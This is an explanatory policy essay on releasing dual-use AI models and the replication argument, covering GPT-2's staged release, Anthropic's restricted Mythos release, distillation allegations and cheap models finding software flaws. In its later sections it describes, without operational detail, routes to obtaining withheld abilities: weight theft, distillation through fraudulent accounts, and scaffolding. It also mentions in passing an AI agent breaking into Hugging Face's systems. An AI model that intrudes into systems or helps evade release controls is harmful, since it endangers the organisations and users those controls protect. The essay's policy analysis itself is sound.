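# Deciding whether to release a dual-use AI model that others can replicate

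## What does the replication argument say about releasing a model?

A company that has trained an AI model must decide who may use it and on what terms. This decision is hardest when the model is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both engineers who want to repair them and intruders who want to exploit them. A developer that fears misuse can withhold the model. The standard objection to withholding, called the replication argument, is that determined actors (people, groups or states willing to spend money, skill and time) can build or obtain an equivalent anyway. Replication here means obtaining a model, or a system built on one, with about the same relevant ability, without the original developer releasing its own.

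A recurring case in the debate is GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs. The American laboratory OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version because people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish the results.

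In April 2026 another American laboratory, Anthropic, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release similarly capable models within six to eighteen months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

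### The release options

How much control a developer keeps depends mostly on who holds the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run, copy and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and outsiders send requests to a service the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open, with several in between.

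| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Its own staff | All use | Everything | Nothing is out |
| Restricted access | Chosen organisations, through a service | Requests and answers | Model, safeguards, terms of use | Any organisation's access |
| Monitored public service | Anyone who signs up | Requests and answers, in far greater volume | Model, safeguards, terms of use | Any account, or the whole service |
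| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers who train their own variants on the provider's machines | Use of the variants | Safeguards around the variants | Any variant or account |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nothing, by default | Later versions only | No copy already downloaded |

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes how partners reached the model through the company's own service or three large cloud platforms, and its *System Card* (2026) states that the terms limited them to cybersecurity work. For later Mythos models, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default so that it can check for misuse. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations only after the US government approved.

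Anthropic also offers the public a version of that model, Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the two as one underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, so Anthropic can offer it more widely. Deciding whether to release even a single model is therefore rarely a yes-or-no choice.

Fine-tuning is further training on data the user chooses. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, which sells hosted fine-tuning, places hosted fine-tuning between an ordinary service and open weights. Users who can retrain a model can push it further towards misuse than users who can only ask it questions, but the provider can still monitor usage, maintain guardrails and revoke access.

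Open weights differ from everything above them in the table because the developer cannot undo the release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer can ask websites to stop distributing the file but cannot recall existing copies, and the people who have them can pass them on. The developer also cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines, where they can remove its safety training by fine-tuning. The UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI, likewise describes the loss of these controls as permanent. It also lists benefits, and some of these come from the same lack of control. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and no provider can alter or retire a model they depend on.

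A developer that withholds a harmless model can correct the mistake by publishing it later, but publishing a dangerous model is irreversible. Withholding can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI opened its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman, they leaked after 12 days.

### The premises

Set out in full, the replication argument runs as follows.

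1. The actors who would do serious harm with the model are determined.
2. Those actors can replicate it.
3. They will do so soon.
4. Releasing the model therefore adds little harm.
5. Withholding it imposes costs on legitimate users, including those who defend against the very misuse in question.

So the developer should release the model.

Premise 4 is supposed to follow from the first three, though it may not. It is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible, so someone can accept the argument and still think the model is dangerous. In 2019 Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI on the ground that such language models were not dangerous. Later that year, when his own team published one, he held that they were dangerous and that the danger was a reason for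 openness.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, gave an early version of nearly the whole argument the day after OpenAI announced GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that replicating the model would cost about $100,000. He thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign power running a disinformation campaign, which could easily afford that. Small organisations could not, even though in his view the only practical defence was to use the same tools to identify such campaigns and push back. These points favoured release, but Howard declined to endorse it. OpenAI later accepted part of the argument, acknowledging when it published the largest GPT-2 in November 2019 that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release".

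The 2026 version of the argument concerns hacking. Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open-weight AI, predicts in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* that attackers will develop models to exploit software flaws, and argues that openness gives defenders the visibility and control they need. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the company's own systems, and the restrictions on Anthropic's model blocked its investigators when they tried to analyse the attack. They turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, according to ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem*. The logs contained stolen passwords, so sending them to an outside service would also have been risky. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026)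 that attackers respect no guardrails and that open models are the fastest way to equip everyone else. His company has a commercial stake in that conclusion, but the restrictions did block its investigators, which is good evidence for premise 5.

Even if all five premises hold, they do not determine which kind of release the developer should choose. Restricted access for defenders removes some of the downside in premise 5 without giving attackers anything, provided that the developer picks the right defenders and that they can send their data to its service. The Hugging Face incident matters here because it is a case where a hosted model, however capable, did not meet the defenders' needs and open weights did.

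Premise 2 is also somewhat loose, since an attacker needs the ability and not the particular model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported that small, cheap open-weight models recovered much of the analysis behind the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that these models had very detailed help, including which parts of the code to look at. Whether Fort's result counts as replication depends on whether an attacker would have the same help.

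The argument came to AI from computer security, where its premises are often true. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) pointed out that software flaws are comparatively easy to find, so attackers may well know of a given flaw already. A vendor can also often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. They doubted that the same holds for AI that imitates people. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and a patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) likewise tentatively judged that open release favours attackers more in AI than in ordinary software. This contrast is less clear for Mythos because the weaknesses it finds are software flaws, which can be patched, although somebody has to write and install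 a very large number of patches.

### Two replies

Supporters of withholding usually grant that some determined actors can replicate the model. Their first reply is that delay has value. They dispute premise 3, or at least the step from "soon" to "little harm" in premise 4, because six months may be soon by the standards of AI policy and still long enough to repair an operating system. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) add a reason to act early, which they call the "access ratchet". They argue that once a technology is easy to use and malicious users have found it worthwhile, it is much harder to deal with than before, and that increased access generally cannot be undone. Howard also considered a couple of months of breathing room a good thing. Anthropic describes the purpose of Project Glasswing as giving defenders a head start.

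However, the value of a delay depends on what people do during it. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two Brown University students who replicated GPT-2, objected that OpenAI's delay lasted several months, while delays in publishing software flaws often last about one month. His comparison is persuasive only if people defending against fake text can finish their work as quickly as a vendor can write a patch.

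The other reply is that restraint shapes norms. This bears on premises 2 and 3, because an attacker can obtain an equivalent model if another laboratory publishes one. A developer who reasons "someone else will release this soon" treats other developers' conduct as fixed, when each of them may be reasoning the same way. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore want researchers to disregard the chance that a rival will publish and to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" In 2019 OpenAI presented its decision to withhold the full model as an experiment for a field that would eventually need publication norms. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company on similar grounds, arguing that attention to the impact and misuse of released models is the only sustainable path for AI research. On this view, a developer may have reason to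 withhold even a mildly dangerous model, because the habit of restraint will matter more for later, stronger ones.

Some laboratories may ignore the agreement and gain an advantage by doing so, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the defector problem. Norms also cannot stop a state from training its own model in secret. The reply from norms is therefore much stronger when the concern is that a rival will publish than when it is that an attacker will build the model unaided. Neither reply is an objection to premise 5.

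### Can, will, and makes no difference

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims: that someone can replicate the model, that the people who would misuse it will replicate it, and that release makes no difference. The Brown students replicated GPT-2 to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same and that partial publication was therefore futile, which is close to the third claim. Their work directly established only the first, by showing that two master's students in computing could replicate the model.

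Whether would-be abusers will replicate a model depends on their skills, budgets and motives. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, written for OpenAI, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted them into three tiers: low-skilled people with few resources, people with moderate programming skill who might build a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. The people they found discussing misuse of GPT-2 online showed little technical understanding. They concluded that OpenAI's staged release, in which it published larger versions step by step, would mainly affect the low and middle tiers. They had little evidence about the top tier because they could not observe it well.

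Shevlane and Dafoe argue that one should consider wrongdoers as a whole, not just the most capable. The actors who gain most from a release are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the model but not to produce it. Premise 1 rests on the unstated assumption that people in this zone do little of the serious harm. That may be true of interference in a national election but not of spam or fraud.

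The cost of running a model can also limit the harm from publishing its weights, whether or not others can replicate it. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert guessed that running a model of Mythos's size would take roughly 100 high-end chips, at something like $10,000 a day. He stressed that the figures were rough. If they are about right, far fewer people could run such a model than could download it, and publishing its weights would add less harm than the number of downloads suggests.

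Even if every abuser would eventually replicate the model, releasing it could still bring the harm forward or make it easier to cause. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of computer-generated faces. People with the right expertise had been able to generate fairly realistic faces of nonexistent people for well over a year before websites appeared that produced one instantly for any visitor. Although experts could already replicate the ability, the websites made a difference because they gave it to people with no technical skill, including those who set up fake accounts. Such people had often used photographs of real people, which a reverse image search could trace to their source, but a wholly generated face has no source to find.

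## What happened when OpenAI held back GPT-2?

GPT-2 was an early test of both arguments. Within nine months OpenAI withheld the model, outsiders replicated it, and OpenAI published it anyway.

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given an opening, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for a page or more. Getting a good sample often took a few tries, and the model sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water.

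OpenAI feared fake news, impersonation, spam and automated abuse on social media. It didn't expect secrecy to last. In the February announcement, OpenAI wrote that withholding the model would initially limit which organisations might reproduce and publish it, and would give researchers more time to discuss the implications. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI had therefore allowed for a replication some months later.

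Many researchers thought the fears were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*.

### The release timetable

OpenAI released four versions in 2019, each roughly two to three times the size of the one before.

| Month | Parameters | Share of full size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
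| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Large collection of sample texts from all four versions, simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Report on misuse, template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Stronger detector, updated report |

The February announcement contained no such timetable. OpenAI said only that it was not releasing the trained model and would discuss the strategy again in six months. In May, when it published the second version, it adopted the term "staged release" and argued that many actors could already train a model of that size. It said this "evolving replication landscape" had influenced its decision. So OpenAI was using a form of the replication argument three months after the announcement, though only for a version much smaller than the full model.

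In August OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, unless its partners' research or misuse of the 774-million version gave it a reason to stop. The partners were four research organisations studying the larger versions under a legal agreement. They had to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it for publication, and OpenAI could refuse permission only on safety grounds. By November other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI said it kept to its plan so that the field would have one complete example of a staged release.

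### The Brown University replication

In August, after OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter version, a group at Brown University published its own model with 1.5 billion parameters. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues stressed in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience in language modelling could reproduce many of OpenAI's results.

The students started from the public code for Grover, a similar model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to study fake news. They changed its training objective to match GPT-2's and kept most of the other settings. OpenAI had not released its training data, but it had said that it collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three points. The students gathered such links from an archive of Reddit posts, extracted the English text, and removed near-duplicates and very short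 documents. They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, and they could not get details from OpenAI despite trying.

The students put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, half of Howard's estimate from February. They did not have to pay it, because Google supplied the computing through a research programme. They compared their model with GPT-2 using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, and reported similar scores on most datasets. This is good evidence that the two models were about equally good at prediction, but the students did not test whether readers found their model's text as convincing as GPT-2's.

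The replication depended heavily on what others had published. Grover's developers supplied the code, and OpenAI supplied the description of the method. OpenAI had also released, with the small versions, the component that converts text into units the model can process. It had mainly withheld the product of an expensive training run. A developer that published less about its method would be harder to copy, so the six months it took to replicate GPT-2 isn't a reliable estimate for other withheld models.

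Others besides the students also replicated GPT-2. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, but it didn't specify which size they had replicated. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, made a copy and decided not to publish it. When OpenAI published its August post, nobody had publicly released a full-size equivalent. The public therefore had to wait roughly six months for a copy, though some groups may have had one privately before then.

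Gokaslan and colleagues published because replication was so easy and because large language models were the best available way to counter the text such models generate. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

OpenAI's own research on detection partly undermines this defensive reason. Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa, a language model that does not generate text, made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity. Outsiders could also train detectors on the sample texts that OpenAI had published in May, which included output from the full model. But without the weights, they could not fine-tune the full model and study the altered output. That was a real loss, because fine-tuning makes detection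 harder and a serious abuser would probably do it. OpenAI had four partners working on the problem, but far more people might have tried if they had had the weights.

### What OpenAI learned

OpenAI used the nine months to study whether people believed GPT-2's text, whether software could detect it and whether anyone was misusing it.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested how credible readers found GPT-2's text. They took 300 news stories from each of the three larger versions, each continuing the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements, but nobody selected the best stories. About 200 people per version each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million version,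 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Some readers noticed errors and explained them away, but none of them said they thought a machine had written the story.

The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, and OpenAI said that the small increase made it more inclined to release the full model. This reasoning about marginal risk depends on the baseline. OpenAI compared the full model with the version it had released in August. If it had instead used the 355-million-parameter version, its largest release before August, the difference would have been 0.84 points and statistically significant. A developer that releases a model in enough steps can make each increase look small, even if the total increase is large.

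OpenAI's best detector identified text from the full model about 95% of the time. OpenAI judged that too low for a detector to work alone, and had estimated in August that a usable system might need 99.9% or better. Accuracy has to be high because people write most text online. Suppose machines write 100 of every 10,000 posts and the detector is right 95% of the time on both machine and human posts. It catches 95 of the machine-written posts but also flags 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so people wrote about five out of six of the flagged posts. OpenAI recommended combining detectors with human judgment and with information about accounts, such as how quickly they post.

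Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, another partner, showed that GPT-2 could be misused. They fine-tuned it on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts, and it produced propaganda that mostly kept to each ideology. OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing spam and phishing, but no sign that they were writing code to carry it out. The discussions had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI attributed them to press coverage of its announcement, which had warned about misuse.

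By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it added that it could not be aware of every threat. It also admitted that "motivated actors" could build their own copies, which concedes premise 2 of the replication argument for those actors. This limits what OpenAI could infer from its monitoring, since a state that had built a copy would have had no reason to discuss it on a public forum. But OpenAI did not concede that such actors had built copies, or that less capable people could. Solaiman and colleagues explained that "security through obscurity", or protection by keeping a method secret, was no longer a valid strategy because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released a smaller version.

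### Did the delay prevent any harm?

Critics of withholding can argue that the delay achieved nothing, since the public had an equivalent model before OpenAI released its own and no wave of fake text followed. Defenders can reply that the delay may have prevented such a wave by giving researchers time to study detection and the public time to become more sceptical. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

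OpenAI had reported no visible misuse by November, although the Brown model had been available since August. This is a little evidence that abusers had not been waiting for the weights, since one would expect at least some visible misuse if they had. Better preparation is not a very convincing explanation for the lack of reports, because OpenAI considered its own detector inadequate. I think it's more likely that GPT-2 was not useful enough to abusers for its release date to matter much.

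That explanation does not support the replication argument either. Releasing GPT-2 may have added little harm because few attackers wanted such a model, not because they could get an equivalent anyway. The record of harm from a model that weak would look the same whether its developer published it at once, after nine months or never, so the case cannot show whether delay prevents harm from a model that attackers do want.

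Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later a co-founder of Anthropic, came to a similar view of the model five years later. Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 375* that all the misuses OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly much later and with significantly better systems. They also seemed to him less significant than OpenAI had expected. The most disruptive use was probably one OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-grade content to make money online.

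Clark thought OpenAI had gone wrong partly by imagining an "evil OpenAI", an abuser as skilled and well funded as itself. Few such organisations exist. Misuse became common only when products like ChatGPT made the technology very easy to use, much as websites had done for computer-generated faces. This counts against premise 1, at least for everyday, observable abuse. Clark also regretted that OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its specific fears, such as impersonation.

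Clark also suspected that withholding GPT-2 encouraged people to replicate it, which would weaken the case for withholding. He thought fewer people would have copied the model if OpenAI had simply published it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong. The Brown post gives him some support. Gokaslan and colleagues began it by explaining that they sought to replicate the model because OpenAI had not released it. If Clark is right, a developer estimating how soon others will replicate a model has to consider how they will react to its being withheld.

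Former colleagues still disagree about whether the caution was excessive. In 2025 OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presented the decision as an example of "outsized caution". The company attributed it to an old belief that AI matching people at all cognitive tasks, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), would arrive in a sudden jump, so the only way to prepare was to practise on weaker systems. Nolan reports that Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected this account. He said that none of the caution rested on expecting a jump, and that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step.

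The documents from 2019 support Brundage on the main point, since OpenAI justified its decision by the risk of misuse and not by any theory of how AGI would arrive. But OpenAI also wanted practice. Clark told MIT Technology Review at the time that the field would need many historical examples of handling high-stakes research if it succeeded in building AGI, and that OpenAI was creating one. A developer can want such practice without expecting a sudden jump to AGI. The decision could therefore have been worthwhile even if GPT-2 was harmless, provided that other developers learned from it.

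### The falling cost of replication

Clark's last objection was that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. He conservatively put the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at $100,000 and estimated that the same job cost $250 to $500 by 2024.

His 2024 figure was a rough calculation, and probably too low for what people were achieving in practice at the time. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who publishes simple programs for training language models, was trying to reproduce GPT-2 at about the same time. He could train the smallest version for $20 but estimated that the full one would take a week and cost $2,500, according to AINews' *Somebody give Andrej some H100s already* (2024).

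In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) reported that in January 2026 he spent about $73 training a model that beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 benchmarks. Training took about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. He calculated that training GPT-2 in 2019 cost roughly $43,000 by multiplying 32 of Google's chips by 168 hours and $8 per chip-hour. Those inputs came from a Reddit thread and a Hugging Face page, not from OpenAI's accounts, but the result is close to the Brown students' $50,000. Both of Karpathy's figures cover a single training run and exclude the cost of designing it.

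The cost had therefore fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or roughly 60% a year on average. Karpathy credited better chips, software, training methods and data. By his estimates, the decline was uneven, with the cost falling about 17-fold in the five years to May 2024 and another 34-fold in the next twenty months, when he and others worked specifically on making such training cheaper.

A drop in cost this large eventually lets almost anyone replicate the model, including the low-skilled abusers whom OpenAI's staged release was most likely to affect. It matters much less for a delay of a few months. Replication still cost about $50,000 when the Brown students published their model, and by the time it cost $73, OpenAI's own weights had been free to download for more than six years.

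## Who can replicate a withheld model, and how?

The Brown students replicated GPT-2 by following the method OpenAI had published. Someone who wants a withheld model's abilities can also train on a stronger model's answers, steal the weights, build a better system around a weaker model, or wait for another developer to publish an equivalent. These routes require very different amounts of computing power, skill, data and time. Premise 2 of the replication argument, that determined actors can replicate the model, may therefore be true of a government but not of a fraudster.

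### Training from published methods

To train an equivalent model from scratch, a group needs a description of the method, a large collection of text, many chips, and engineers who can keep a long training run going. For example, when OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, it described the method and settings but withheld the weights and training code. About two years passed before outsiders could get the weights of another model of that size.

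The researcher Ben Cottier later estimated how much the missing code had slowed two groups that tried to match GPT-3. EleutherAI, a mostly part-time collective, spent about fourteen months on GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Cottier's best guess was that published code would have saved it two months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to six months. For Meta, which built the full-sized OPT-175B, he guessed only two weeks, with an interval of one to six weeks. Meta had more engineers, and more experienced ones, so it could write the code itself with little delay. Cottier said he was highly uncertain about such figures.

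Cottier thought EleutherAI lost about four more weeks (one to ten) because it had to assemble and process its own training data. But OpenAI's published settings saved perhaps two weeks (zero to six), since EleutherAI could not afford to find good ones by trial and error. He valued those settings at 8% of the computing cost of replicating GPT-3, or $440,000, which implies a total of about $5.5 million.

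Code and data therefore account for roughly three of EleutherAI's fourteen months. Most of the rest presumably went on engineering and getting enough chips, which OpenAI could not have prevented. OpenAI made everyone go through this process by withholding the weights. A developer worried about misuse should care most about the weights, because anyone who has them can skip the training. Withholding code mainly slows groups that lack experience.

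A developer can also keep its method secret, but rivals gain a good deal just from learning that a result is possible. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, within seven months and with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several laboratories produced similar models within months.

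Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, nevertheless doubts that a poorer developer can catch up in every area by copying methods. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. A follower has to work out which ideas matter and then start a training run that might last three months, while the leaders move further ahead. The leaders can also copy whatever the follower publishes.

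An attacker does not need a model that matches the leader at everything. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which tested the model for Anthropic, found that it was strong at building complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview is. By the time those results were published, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a company with less than a tenth of Anthropic's 2025 computing budget had developed a similar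 ability in the area that worried Anthropic most.

### Distillation

Z.ai may have relied on another company's model to do this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that over ten days in June, Z.ai used 273 fraudulent accounts to collect the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly available Anthropic model, to train its GLM models. This is a form of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

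In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to answer the same prompts in the same way. In the original form of distillation, the student also learns from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word, but a rival using a hosted service normally sees only the text. The teacher's written reasoning is especially valuable because the student can learn from it how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

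Distillation uses little data by the standards of AI training. Epoch AI calculates that developers have distilled DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens (words and fragments of words).

Lambert stresses in *How distillation is used today* that a laboratory with distilled data still has to do a lot of filtering and further training before its model approaches the best. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that the major gains in ability come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks whose results a program can check and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Distillation thus saves a capable laboratory computing power and data, but a criminal group that collected millions of Claude's answers would not have replicated Claude if it had no means of training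 a large model.

It is uncertain how close distillation can bring a follower to the leader. In one of the cases Epoch AI examined, a model with 32 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 94% on a mathematics test, against 97% for R1 itself. On difficult science questions it scored 62% against R1's 72%, and a much smaller distilled model scored 34%. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guessed that distillation could shrink a tenfold gap in computing severalfold without closing it. It expected distillation to save much more computing for a developer that wanted only a narrow set of abilities. In July 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly wrote that distillation could not give China equal or better models but could bring it within a few months of the American frontier.

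### The 2026 allegations

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. By September it had alleged 151 million exchanges by Alibaba and 23 million by Moonshot between May and July, and 12 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July. It also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training.

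The US government made the same general charge. In an April memorandum, the White House science office found "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China, according to CNAS (2026). In July, White House official Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model (Reuters, *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*, 2026). OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

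None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba, also accused, had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In an earlier statement, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that the practice was widespread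 in both countries. The claim that distillation is widespread is a reason to doubt that it is always wrong, but it makes the ministry's denial less convincing.

The evidence for these accusations varies in strength. Anthropic relies on specific records, including account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check those records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but the records are still much better evidence than Kratsios offered about Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for his claim, and Lambert thought the timing made it unlikely that Fable had contributed to the model at all. None of this establishes how much any company gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes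 the benefits as very uneven, with large boosts in areas where a laboratory has not yet built its own training process.

Kimi K3's hacking ability was well below that of the best American models. The British AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading American models, with their safeguards off, gained the highest level of control in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. On a cyber range, a simulated computer network used to measure multi-step attacks, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading models.

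The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's safeguards explain the gap, because they block advanced hacking requests and so give a rival few such answers to train on. But in Anthropic's own research, a student model could gain dangerous abilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, also cites an earlier Z.ai model's cybersecurity results as evidence against the White House's claim that distilled models fall short of the original.

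Restricted access stops people from distilling a model directly if they cannot query it. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. A follower can still distil the developer's public models and train the dangerous ability separately. Anthropic's and Axios' accounts together suggest that Z.ai did roughly this.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes the weights gets the withheld model itself, without needing training data or a training run. The thief does need a way past the developer's security and enough hardware to run the model. If Lambert's rough figure of 100 high-end chips for a model of Mythos's size is right, some criminal groups would struggle to run the stolen model, but a state would not.

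Theft can also happen at any time, even before the developer announces the model. A developer that withholds a model to gain six months therefore has to protect the weights for six months, even if its rivals are progressing slowly. The replication argument is strongest against a developer with poor security, although the natural remedy is better security, not publication.

Stealing access to a hosted model is easier. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a customer's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. But the developer's safeguards still apply to anyone using a stolen key, and the developer can cancel the key.

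### Building a better system around a weaker model

A language model by itself only responds to the text it receives. To search software for flaws, someone has to build a system around the model that chooses which code to examine, runs tests, repeats failed attempts and discards false alarms. An attacker without access to Mythos could improve this system instead of the model. That requires security expertise, but little computing power and no training data.

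Fort's April 2026 test of cheap models is the main evidence for this route. Fort founded AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, so he benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. He gave eight models the part of the FreeBSD operating system that contained one of the showcased flaws Mythos had found, and some context about how the code worked. All eight recognised the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

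On a subtler flaw, which had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, Fort's grades for the models ranged from A+ to F. One model that had done well on the FreeBSD flaw described the OpenBSD code as robust.

After a critic pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort tested six models three times each on both versions. Every model found the flaw in the original every time, but only one reliably told the two versions apart. The other five flagged the repaired code at least once, and three of them did so every time. This greatly weakens the first result, because a model that calls almost any code flawed will also seem to find every real flaw.

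*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* also objects that finding a flaw in a large codebase is a different task from finding one in code that Fort had already picked out. Fort acknowledged that he had not tested whether a system could pick out the relevant code, and assumed that a well-designed one would.

Two other security companies gave models less help. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models, three leading closed ones and two that Semgrep counted as open source. Each model got eight attempts at finding each flaw when given the whole file containing it. None fully identified either flaw, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times. Results improved considerably when Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, a short section of the file. All three closed models then recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw every time.

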